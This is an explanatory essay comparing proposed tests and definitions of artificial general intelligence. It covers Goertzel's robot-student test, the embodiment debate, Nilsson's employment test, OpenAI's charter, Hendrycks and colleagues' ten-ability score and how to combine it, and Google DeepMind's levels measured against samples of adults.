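Goertzel, one of the twelve researchers behind the coffee rules, also proposed a test for a robot student. He would accept that AGI exists once a robot can enrol at a human university, "take classes in the same way as humans, and get its degree". In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) calls graduation a relatively straightforward sign of human-level AGI and finds partial progress much harder to measure.

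The test is attractive because the university sets the tasks, marks them and decides the standard, all of which a developer might otherwise do in a way that suits itself. A degree also takes years, so the machine has to remember in the third year what it learned in the first. But Goertzel's wording covers both a mathematics degree and a nursing degree with hospital placements, which would require very different machines.

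Adams and colleagues described a similar high school scenario in more detail. The machine appears as an avatar in a virtual copy of the classroom, shown to the real students on a big screen. It receives the textbooks and everything that happens in the room in symbolic form, with help from hidden staff if necessary, so it does not have to see, hear or keep its balance. It still has to learn at the pace of a human student and understand its classmates. The testers look at how it works through problems with the other students, survey them about it, and may also measure whether its presence affects how much they learn.

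This version requires a social life but not a body. A distance learner can do without much of the social life too, which reduces the test to a long series of exams. Exams alone are a poor guide, as Mitchell warned. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, explains that the designers of human tests assume everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. GPT-4 had already passed the US bar exam by 2023, but *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) reports that few people were then claiming AGI had arrived.

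The nearest attempt at the full test is at the Shanghai Theatre Academy. Xinhua's *China's first robot PhD student embarks on artistic AI journey* (2025) reports that the academy has admitted Xueba 01, a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, to a four-year doctoral programme in digital performance design, where it will focus on traditional Chinese opera. According to NDTV's *Robots Replacing Students?* (2025), the robot has a virtual student ID and will attend classes, rehearse operas and complete a dissertation.

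Xueba 01 does not take classes the way human students do. Engineers at a partner university record professional performers with motion-capture equipment and turn the recordings into training data. The academy's part is closer to teaching. A professor might explain a character's background and motives, and the robot responds by proposing how to perform the role. When the programme began, the robot could sing pieces from three kinds of opera, but one of its supervisors told Xinhua that its movements lacked smoothness and aesthetic appeal. If it graduates in 2029, the degree will be weak evidence of general intelligence, because the academy that awards it also runs the project and a doctorate in one art form covers a narrow range of abilities.

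### Does general intelligence need a body?

A robot student and a coffee-making robot both need bodies, so no chatbot can pass these tests, however capable it is. Tan and Jaiswal agree with this restriction, arguing that general intelligence cannot emerge in a system without embodiment (a body that senses and acts) and that only success in the physical world would convincingly demonstrate such intelligence.

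They start from the limits of language. Suppose someone asks whether she can eat a banana. The answer depends on whose banana it is, whether she is allergic, whether the meal has started and whether the banana is made of wax. Even if she is asking only about ripeness, any explanation eventually relies on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm. A sentence such as "bananas can be eaten" leaves all this out, and a sentence that included it all would be too long to use. Planning also depends on physical facts. A robot cannot plan a route through a building unless it knows whether it will fit under the ceiling and whether the floor will hold it.

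One reply is that steering and gripping belong to robotics, whereas AGI is about learning, planning and reasoning. Tan and Jaiswal answer that the same logic would also allow removing vision and then language, until only abstract reasoning was left. AI researchers spent decades studying reasoning in isolation, which removed much of what makes the real problem hard.

Their argument about demonstration is weaker, because what intelligence requires doesn't depend on what would persuade researchers. They expect that only a long trial in the uncontrolled physical world will convince people that AGI has arrived, since neither superhuman chess nor wide knowledge did. Some people have already been convinced by less. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, as saying that AGI had arrived after the release of GPT-6 Astra, a model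 with no body.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues take the opposite view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), and offer two examples. Stephen Hawking could barely move for much of his life and spoke through a computer, yet his intelligence was plain. If an alien contacted us by radio, its messages could convince us that it was intelligent before we knew whether it had hands.

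Both examples count heavily against making a system prove itself by physical work, but less against the claim that a mind needs a body to develop. Hawking had about two decades of walking, falling over and eating before he became ill, and the alien at the other end of the radio link presumably has some kind of body. Tan and Jaiswal could accept both cases and still say that the intelligence developed through a body.

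Language models are a better test of that claim. In 2023 Tan and Jaiswal pointed out that the models made up facts and did badly on common-sense questions. Models without bodies have since learned to operate ordinary computer programs and carry out long software tasks, and GPT-6 Astra helped prove a new result about the gaps between prime numbers. The models probably do have bodily experience at second hand, because people with bodies wrote the text they learned from. But defending the claim this way gives up its main point, because it means that a system can get what it needs without a body of its own.

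Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment may allow this. It covers engagement with "a physical or virtual environment", so a simulated body would qualify, and perhaps even a program that watches a screen and moves a mouse.

Physical work is still a large part of what people do, so a system that can do none of it has less breadth than a person. This seems a good reason to report physical and cognitive abilities separately, but it is a weak reason to require physical abilities for artificial general intelligence.

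### Nilsson's employment test

Paid jobs draw on both kinds of ability. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the main passage of his proposal. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could measure partial progress, which Goertzel found hard to do, by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably.

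Nilsson illustrated what he meant with 22 occupations from an American job listing, including receptionist, dishwasher, computer programmer, roofer's helper, paralegal, home health aide, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to complain that machines would never do all of these jobs, as humans do, and his answer was, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

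Later in the paper Nilsson relaxed the condition, so that machines need only have the potential to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. One reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. The change was sensible because, as Davis observes, a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it. Machines may therefore put people out of work without being able to do what those people did, so employment figures are a poor measure of what machines can do. MIRI's post suggests testing the potential directly, with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. Its author leaned towards Nilsson's test as a working definition of AGI.

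Nilsson wrote of AI "programs" in the plural, so a large collection of narrow specialists could pass his test, a common loophole in lists of tasks. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement" approach, in which the only general component is a switch that sends each task to the right specialist. In the abstract of his paper, Nilsson argues instead for building general-purpose systems that can learn, and be taught, any of thousands of jobs, but his test does not require this.

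*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a variant that largely closes the loophole. A judge designs several days of work, which the system does through a computer. For example, it might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, receiving feedback throughout. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. If the judge keeps the choice of job secret, developers cannot build a specialised system for it in advance, and the training period directly tests whether the system can learn. One job is a small sample, so a careful judge would set several. The system gets only what a remote worker without a webcam would have, so the test excludes physical jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper.

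### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter sets a similar standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson required only that a system do people's jobs acceptably. Outperforming people is harder, but the charter requires it only for most work. "Autonomous" presumably rules out a system that needs someone to supervise every step. "Systems" is plural again, so a group of specialized systems might still qualify.

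The charter does not state how to measure "most", and the choice of measure can decide whether a system qualifies. In an invented economy of 100 workers, 40 do office work for $100,000 a year each and 60 do manual work for $50,000. The office workers earn $4 million of the $7 million total, or 57%. A system that outperformed every office worker but could do no manual work would therefore outperform humans at most of the work if work is measured by wages, but at only 40% of it if measured by number of workers.

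The value of work also changes as machines improve. When a machine does a task cheaply, the price of the task usually falls, and the task makes up a smaller part of the economy. The most valuable work left is then whatever the machine cannot do. In principle, a system could keep failing to meet the charter's definition because it lowers the value of the work it does well. Using the jobs and wages of a year before the system existed would prevent this, but the definition would still leave out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, which takes plenty of general intelligence.

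These details can matter outside philosophy, since OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft has also referred to AGI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a single moment, and that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. He is probably right if the definition depends on a share of all work and nobody has settled how to calculate that share.

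### Could any person pass?

A common objection to job-based tests is that no human could pass them. Nobody has ever been able to do half of all jobs, let alone better than the people who hold them, so a system could match any person alive and still fail.

One reply is that many jobs take only weeks to learn. A healthy adult who speaks the local language could probably become an acceptable dishwasher, hand packer, receptionist or security guard within a month. Roughly half of the occupations on Nilsson's list seem to be this quick to learn. Others, such as financial examiner or geographer, normally take years of study.

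How well the reply works depends on what "half of all jobs" means. A capable adult might well be able to learn the jobs that half of all workers hold, because some of the easiest jobs to learn employ a great many people. The claim is much less plausible if it means half of all distinct occupations, with "geographer" counting as much as "retail salesperson".

The reply also changes what the test measures, from what someone can do now to what they could learn to do. Nobody would have to master every job at once, because an examiner could draw one at random, allow three weeks of training, and then judge the work. Many adults would pass often, and a machine could take the test on the same terms. MIRI's post goes further and argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the vocational exams if they had a lifetime to prepare for each, and that a general machine, which never sleeps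 and forgets almost nothing, should get through the training far faster.

This defence works for Nilsson, who wanted only acceptable performance, but not for OpenAI's charter, since three weeks of training will not make a newcomer better than experienced staff. The charter in effect compares one system, or one family of systems, with the entire workforce, each member working in their own trade. A system that met this standard would be superhuman in breadth, and its arrival would matter enormously to anyone who works for a living, so it is worth naming. But a system could fall far short of the standard and still be as general as any person, so the standard is too strict to require for general intelligence.

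### How current systems do at paid work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, came close to running Nilsson's test literally, for work done at a computer. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. The projects represented more than 6,000 hours of work, worth over $140,000. They gave each AI agent (a model that can use tools and work through many steps on its own) the client's brief and files. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

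That was in October 2025, and the figure is now badly out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model's release in September 2026, gives more recent scores on other tests. It lists Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0 as tests of computer use and AutomationBench as a test of professional work:

| System | Agents' Last Exam | AutomationBench | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
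| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% | 18.1% | 65.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 31.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 26.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% | 17.4% | – |

Astra scored more than twice as high on AutomationBench as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. It was also faster in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with about 75 for Sol. On OpenAI's internal tests, Astra scored 50.0% in design and 40.9% in data science.

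None of these percentages measures Nilsson's fraction of jobs. The OSWorld figures include credit for unfinished tasks, and an employer may have little use for half a task. The difference between a task and a job matters even more. If a job consists of ten consecutive steps and a system has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it completes the job only 35% of the time (0.9^10). A system that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better.

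## The "well-educated adult" score

When an AI agent botches a two-week project, the failure alone does not show whether it planned badly, forgot its instructions or misread a diagram. Psychologists have spent a century designing tests that separate these abilities in people. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and 32 co-authors adapted the tests for machines in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose abilities match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and score systems on a scale where 100% means AGI. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models who has since proposed ten tasks of his own.

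The score covers what one educated person can typically do. It does not require the combined expertise of a whole workforce, as OpenAI's charter in effect does. Nor does it require economic results, since, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. They also define several other kinds of AI separately, including dangerous ones that could arrive before AGI.

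### The theory behind the tests

The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Its main tool is factor analysis, in which researchers give many people a variety of tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at completing number series also tend to be good at puzzles with shapes, but not especially good at remembering names, the first two tests probably draw on a shared ability that the third does not.

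A century of such studies has produced a hierarchy of abilities. The bottom level has dozens of narrow ones, such as finding the rule behind a pattern. The level above has broad ones, such as reasoning and processing speed. Most versions also have a single general factor, called *g*, at the top, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others.

Psychologists disagree about how much *g* explains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares this dispute to the one in 2023, when reactions split along similar lines after researchers claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten broad abilities a tenth of the score rather than trying to estimate *g* in machines. In people, reasoning about unfamiliar problems strongly predicts performance on other tests, which would be a reason to give it more weight. They give it no extra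 weight because the same correlation may not hold in machines.

Other researchers have drawn different lists from the same theory, so it narrows the choice of abilities but does not settle it. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) each keep five domains, including sensory and motor ability as one domain, and sort them into two groups. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces eight of the ten abilities to two, roughly knowledge and reasoning, and drops vision and hearing.

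### Ten abilities and how to grade them

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is worth ten points:

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
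| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Decide whether two short tunes are the same | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat pattern folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
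| Speed | Close browser tabs with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The abilities are divided into 47 scored parts, with between two and ten for each ability, and a system usually earns points by reaching a pass mark. In speech recognition, for example, it gets two points for mishearing fewer than 5.83% of words in clear recordings, which is the human rate, and two more for matching people on noisy recordings. For full marks in science, it needs the top grade in two of three subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. Another part uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver chooses the missing piece of a pattern. A system gets no points if it does worse than the median person and full marks if it reaches the 90th percentile.

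Ability beyond the pass mark earns no extra points. A model that can prove new theorems still gets only ten points for mathematics, so its extra mathematical ability cannot make up for a bad memory.

Many parts have no numerical pass mark, so the grader has to judge from a description and some examples. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this deliberately so that graders could use the best test available at the time, or reword the questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. But two careful graders could give the same system different totals, so small differences between scores should not count for much.

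### What GPT-5 could and could not do

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". A third of GPT-5's 30-point improvement over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, because the GPT-4 they graded had neither. The scores for speed and for both kinds of long-term memory did not change.

About half of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed were for memory: ten for storage, six for working memory and six for retrieval. Four of the retrieval points were for not making things up. To earn them, a system that can't look anything up must invent answers to fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions.

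These results are now more than a year old. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published one for a 2026 model. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4 in an agent harness would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues thought 100% was unlikely within a year. Models have since become much more capable, so 57% is almost certainly too low for current ones, though we can only guess by how much until someone grades them.

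### Adding the scores or multiplying them

The 57% total is the sum of ten equally weighted ability scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. If the comparison is right, adding the scores is a strange way to combine them, because a point lost for memory counts the same as a point lost for anything else.

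There are stricter rules. One takes the lowest of the ten scores. Another, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten percentages together and takes the tenth root. For GPT-5 this gives:

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

The zero for storage cancels everything else. The next table also includes a hypothetical GPT-5 whose storage score is 30% and whose other scores are the same:

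| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 30% |

By the average, fixing part of the memory problem hardly matters. By the geometric mean, it makes nearly all the difference.

The hypothetical case comes from Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, who proposes a compromise between the rules. He starts from a family of averages:

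M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here the s values are the ten scores and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it becomes the minimum. Fourati calculates M for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (His ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, a point above the published total.)

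Fourati argues, plausibly, that human abilities depend on one another, so a serious weakness in one area holds back the rest. For example, reasoning uses working memory, and learning requires storing what is learned. He also observes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. That is weak support, because there is no particular reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to agree.

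The main difficulty with multiplying is the zeros. Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% instead, the mean would have been about 39%. A system can also score zero without lacking the ability entirely. To earn anything for visual reasoning, it must score above 80% on five different tests, so a system that got 79% on all five would receive the same zero as one that could not see. GPT-5's zero for storage probably reflects an absent ability, but multiplying penalizes both kinds of zero equally.

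The choice of rule for combining the ten scores affects how far away AGI seems, but not what counts as AGI. Since no ability can earn more than ten points, the total reaches 100 only if all ten scores are perfect, in which case the average, the geometric mean and the minimum are also 100%. A system must get full marks on all 47 parts to pass, so it matters whether each part belongs on the list. A general system with a 99% chance of full marks on each part, independently of the others, would reach 100% only about 62% of the time (0.99^47).

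### Necessary abilities and human traits

Some parts of the score seem necessary for general intelligence, at least in some form. It is hard to imagine a generally intelligent system that could not draw conclusions, find rules, notice when the rules had changed, plan, or keep a few things in mind at once. Common sense and some sense of what one does not know probably belong here too. Together with long-term storage, these abilities account for about 26 points.

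Storage is the least certain of them. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests but needed care for the rest of his life. His case suggests that a mind can keep its general intelligence without storing anything new, but that it could not have developed it that way and could not do most of what adults do.

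At the other extreme, about nine points reward traits that people happen to have:

- Two are for reaction times, such as how fast a system responds to a blue flash. The standard is the average educated adult, whose speed depends on nerves and muscles. A mind that took a full second to notice the flash could still be a brilliant chemist.
- One is for moving a pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues allow a virtual mouse, so the system does not need a hand, but a program that can close a browser tab with a command does not need a mouse either. They also relate the speed tests partly to "psychomotor speed", which sits awkwardly with leaving out movement.
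- Three are for a voice that sounds natural and converses without long pauses.
- Two are for keeping a beat and judging music.
- One is for popular culture. In a sample question, the tester plays the opening of *White Christmas*, stops before the end of a line and asks for the next word. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and that those on culture are centred on the United States.

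These nine points hardly affect the score of a system like GPT-5. It earned two or three of them, so removing all nine would raise its score only from 57% to about 60%. But a system that had none of these traits and was perfect at everything else would score only 91% and never count as AGI, which would be a clear false rejection.

The remaining 65 points are harder to classify. Many are for knowledge and skills that people learn at school. Aristotle would have scored nothing for calculus or English usage, but he was presumably as generally intelligent as anyone who passes those tests today. He could have learned both subjects, which is what matters. Vision and hearing raise a similar problem, since a system might get its information from radar or written reports. These parts of the score seem reasonable as a description of what educated adults can do, but weak as requirements for every general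 intelligence.

### Long contexts, search tools and memory

In the tests of long-term storage, more than in the others, the score depends on *how* a system does a task. The tester presents some material, gives the system two days' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then starts a new session. The system might have to answer questions about a 3,000-word story, encrypt a message with a cipher it learned by name, or remember that the user likes the Oxford comma. It is not allowed to use external tools.

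Developers can work around a model's poor memory by putting a whole project's files into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, or by letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another, and do not count them as memory. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that search tools hide the fact that the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting record of its own experiences that it can update.

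Hendrycks and colleagues seem right that searching the internet is no substitute for memory, since a search engine finds what other people have written, not what a user told the system last Tuesday. But a system that writes notes and consults them later does have a record of that conversation. It is not obvious why the record should count as memory if it is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but not if it is stored in a text file. Hendrycks and colleagues are open to an added component, as long as it keeps adjusting the weights.

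Their other complaints are predictions about performance, which a test can check. If long contexts stop working after weeks of experience, systems that rely on them will fail a test that covers weeks of experience, so nobody needs to ban the method. If such a system passes, a ban would reject it for its inner workings despite its ability. A good test would include questions that nobody could have prepared notes for. The battery already has some of these, such as whether one topic came up in conversation before or after another.

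A ban makes more sense for diagnosis, since it can help engineers find which part of a system to improve. A psychologist may take away someone's pencil to measure their memory span, but she would not conclude that a person who relies on a diary lacks general intelligence.

The battery does not apply the principle consistently, either. Its questions on current affairs allow search, and GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that lets it write out intermediate steps before it answers. Writing out steps uses a strength in writing to make up for weaker unaided reasoning, which also looks like a contortion.

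Such decisions can change a result greatly. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

### Who could score 100%?

Hendrycks and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests. That is a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, since an ordinary graduate would not get full marks.

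An adult who earned full marks would be very unusual. Full marks for reasoning require reaching the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, which only about one person in ten does. That adult would also need multivariable calculus, competition-level algebra, top exam grades in several subjects, a good ear for music and quick reactions. A profoundly deaf professor would lose most of the points for hearing.

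Three points are for producing pictures and short videos, such as a clip of a bear catching a fish, which no human can do unaided. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to make complicated images, but include the task because they see turning ideas into pictures as an important part of modern intelligence. Perhaps it is, but the standard is then inconsistent, because it allows the well-educated adult a tool such as a camera while denying the AI a notebook.

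"A Definition of AGI" reports no sample of adults who took the whole battery, so there is no human baseline and GPT-5's score of 57% is hard to interpret. If typical well-educated adults scored 95%, GPT-5 would be far below them. If they scored 70%, it would be fairly close, and most of them would not meet the definition.

### Tests made for people

A criterion this strict could still be useful as a sufficient condition if the tests measure the same abilities in machines as in people. Mitchell and Davis had similar doubts about exams.

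*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of tests of attitudes and morality, explains that psychologists check a test on a representative sample of the people it is meant for before relying on it. Aguilera Briones objects that this check does not carry over to machines.

GPT-4, for example, scored zero for recognising letters and full marks for writing. This would be baffling in a person, since nobody learns to write essays before learning the alphabet. But language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so questions that test early literacy in a child mostly tested the format of GPT-4's input.

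The Stroop task, which the battery uses to test how quickly a system can name things, has the opposite problem. People name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they slow down when the word names a different colour. To pass, a system must slow down by less than 90 milliseconds. A machine that took a minute over every word, whether or not the word matched the ink, would pass that part of the test because it would not slow down at all.

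The theory's categories come from correlations between abilities in people, and those correlations make short intelligence tests informative. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly also follow a film and remember yesterday, so a psychologist can infer a great deal from a few results. GPT-5 could do calculus but stored nothing from one session to the next. If machines can have some abilities without the others that usually accompany them in people, full marks on 47 parts are much weaker evidence of ability on a 48th than they would be for a person.

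Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. His examples of tasks that models did badly in early 2026 include organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, which takes more than a couple of days, and running a vending machine while customers try to cheat. The battery gives planning one point out of 100, and its sample planning problem is to fit three cities into a two-week holiday.

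## Google DeepMind's levels measured against samples of adults

Researchers at Google DeepMind rate a system by the share of adults in a sample that it outperforms, rather than by whether it reaches a set score. The ten-ability score in *A Definition of AGI* uses no such sample.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced the levels in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They wanted something like the levels of driving automation, which let people discuss policy for partly self-driving cars without first agreeing on when a car really drives itself.

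### Five levels of performance

Morris and colleagues grade a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do that well. The examples in this table are their own approximate ratings:

| Level | Pass mark | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
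| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system earns a level by reaching the pass mark for that level on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were competent at short essays and simple code, but Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging" overall because they did worse at most other tasks, including mathematics. They thought "Competent AGI" was closest to most existing definitions of AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work, was closer to "Exceptional".

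The scale for generality is much cruder, with only two levels, narrow and general. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or say how many a system must pass to count as general. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people are not good at everything either. Without a list, anyone who rates a newer model on this scale has to rely on judgement.

### What the levels leave out

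The first of Morris and colleagues' six principles is to judge an AGI by its capabilities, not its processes, so it need not think like a person or be conscious. They take the success of language models, which don't learn the way people do, as a sign that brain-like processes are unnecessary. Their standard uses people only to measure how good an answer is.

The other principles remove more human traits from the requirements. Physical skill makes a system more general but is not required. The system also does not have to be in use, because laws or safety concerns could prevent people from using a capable machine. Nilsson changed his employment test in much the same way. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if a computer cannot mark them automatically.

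Morris and colleagues do require metacognition, which for them includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Requiring learning seems fair, because nobody can prepare a system for every task it will meet. They want systems to ask for help partly for safety reasons. A very capable system that never asked for help might be dangerous to use, but that alone would not make it unintelligent.

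### Ten faculties

The 2026 framework by Burnell, Morris, Legg and colleagues begins to supply the missing tasks. For each of its ten faculties, testers plot where a system falls among the people in the sample.

Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance outside the laboratory.

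The list comes from research on human minds, and Burnell and colleagues think parts of it probably won't matter for machines. They mostly follow the principle of ignoring how a system works. For example, they do not divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because that division describes the brain and may not suit a computer. A system that remembers by writing notes to itself could presumably get full credit from them, but not from Hendrycks and colleagues. They do not count speed as a faculty either, though they say testers should report it.

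The framework lists the ability to produce internal thoughts under "generation", but this item fits badly. Burnell and colleagues say it may be impossible to evaluate, and it is hard to see why a system that does everything else on the list should also need thoughts that nobody can check.

The framework is still mostly a plan. Its published profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a public competition to build the missing tests on Kaggle, a website for data scientists.

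### A percentile of whom?

The two DeepMind papers compare AI systems with different samples of adults. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so they would measure a system's English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, whether or not they have the relevant skill.

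The choice of sample can make a large difference. Suppose 50 people in a representative sample of 1,000 can write computer programs. A system as good as the median programmer beats 25 of them, plus the 950 people who cannot program. That puts it at the 97.5th percentile of the whole sample but only the 50th percentile of programmers. Even a system at the 99th percentile of the whole sample would beat only 40 of the 50 programmers, or 80%, so it would fall short of "Expert". For a skill that nearly everyone has, such as following a conversation, a system's percentile would be almost the same in both samples.

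An employer choosing between a machine and a programmer needs to know how the machine compares with programmers. As a test of general intelligence, though, comparing a system with skilled adults has the same problem as OpenAI's charter, because the system is compared with novelists at writing and with accountants at accounting. An ordinary adult is skilled at only a few things, so she would probably rate as "Emerging" if the list contained many specialised tasks.

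In practice, researchers often test whoever is easy to find. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that many human baselines come from graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers, and that such groups are unlike most of humanity. They would use the population of the whole world instead, with a scale on which each step up means that a fixed factor fewer people can do the task:

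L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's people who would succeed, and B is the factor. If B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate how everyone would do from the results of people who took a test. The model has to allow for differences in age, schooling, health and language. When they checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from part of it, the best versions made only small errors. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the method works for people unlike anyone in the original samples, who are the people it is supposed to add.

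A wider sample of adults can make the standard easier to meet. Including people who never learned to read would lower the human score on most written tests, so a system could score above the world's average adult but below the average school-leaver. Experts are a much narrower sample, and Romero and colleagues report that they average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A system that scored 60% would fall below the experts but would almost certainly score above a representative sample of adults.

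### Time, tools and motivation

People also do worse if they are bored, rushed or missing the right equipment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, warns that a badly run human test can produce an artificially low baseline. It recommends giving people enough time, suitable tools and strong incentives, such as payment for good results. A low baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a weapons test, and would make it look more intelligent than it is in a test for AGI. A company that wanted to announce AGI would therefore have little reason to pay its participants well.

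Deciding which tools to allow is harder now that many people work with AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people did the same tasks as an AI agent, with a soft limit of four hours and permission to use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. On most tasks, the agent did worse than the better of the two human attempts. Morris and colleagues support allowing such help, arguing that a self-driving car's safety should be judged against that of a driver who has modern safety technology, since that is the realistic alternative. This makes sense for deciding whether to use a machine, but less sense for measuring human intelligence, because part of the "human" score then comes from another AI system.

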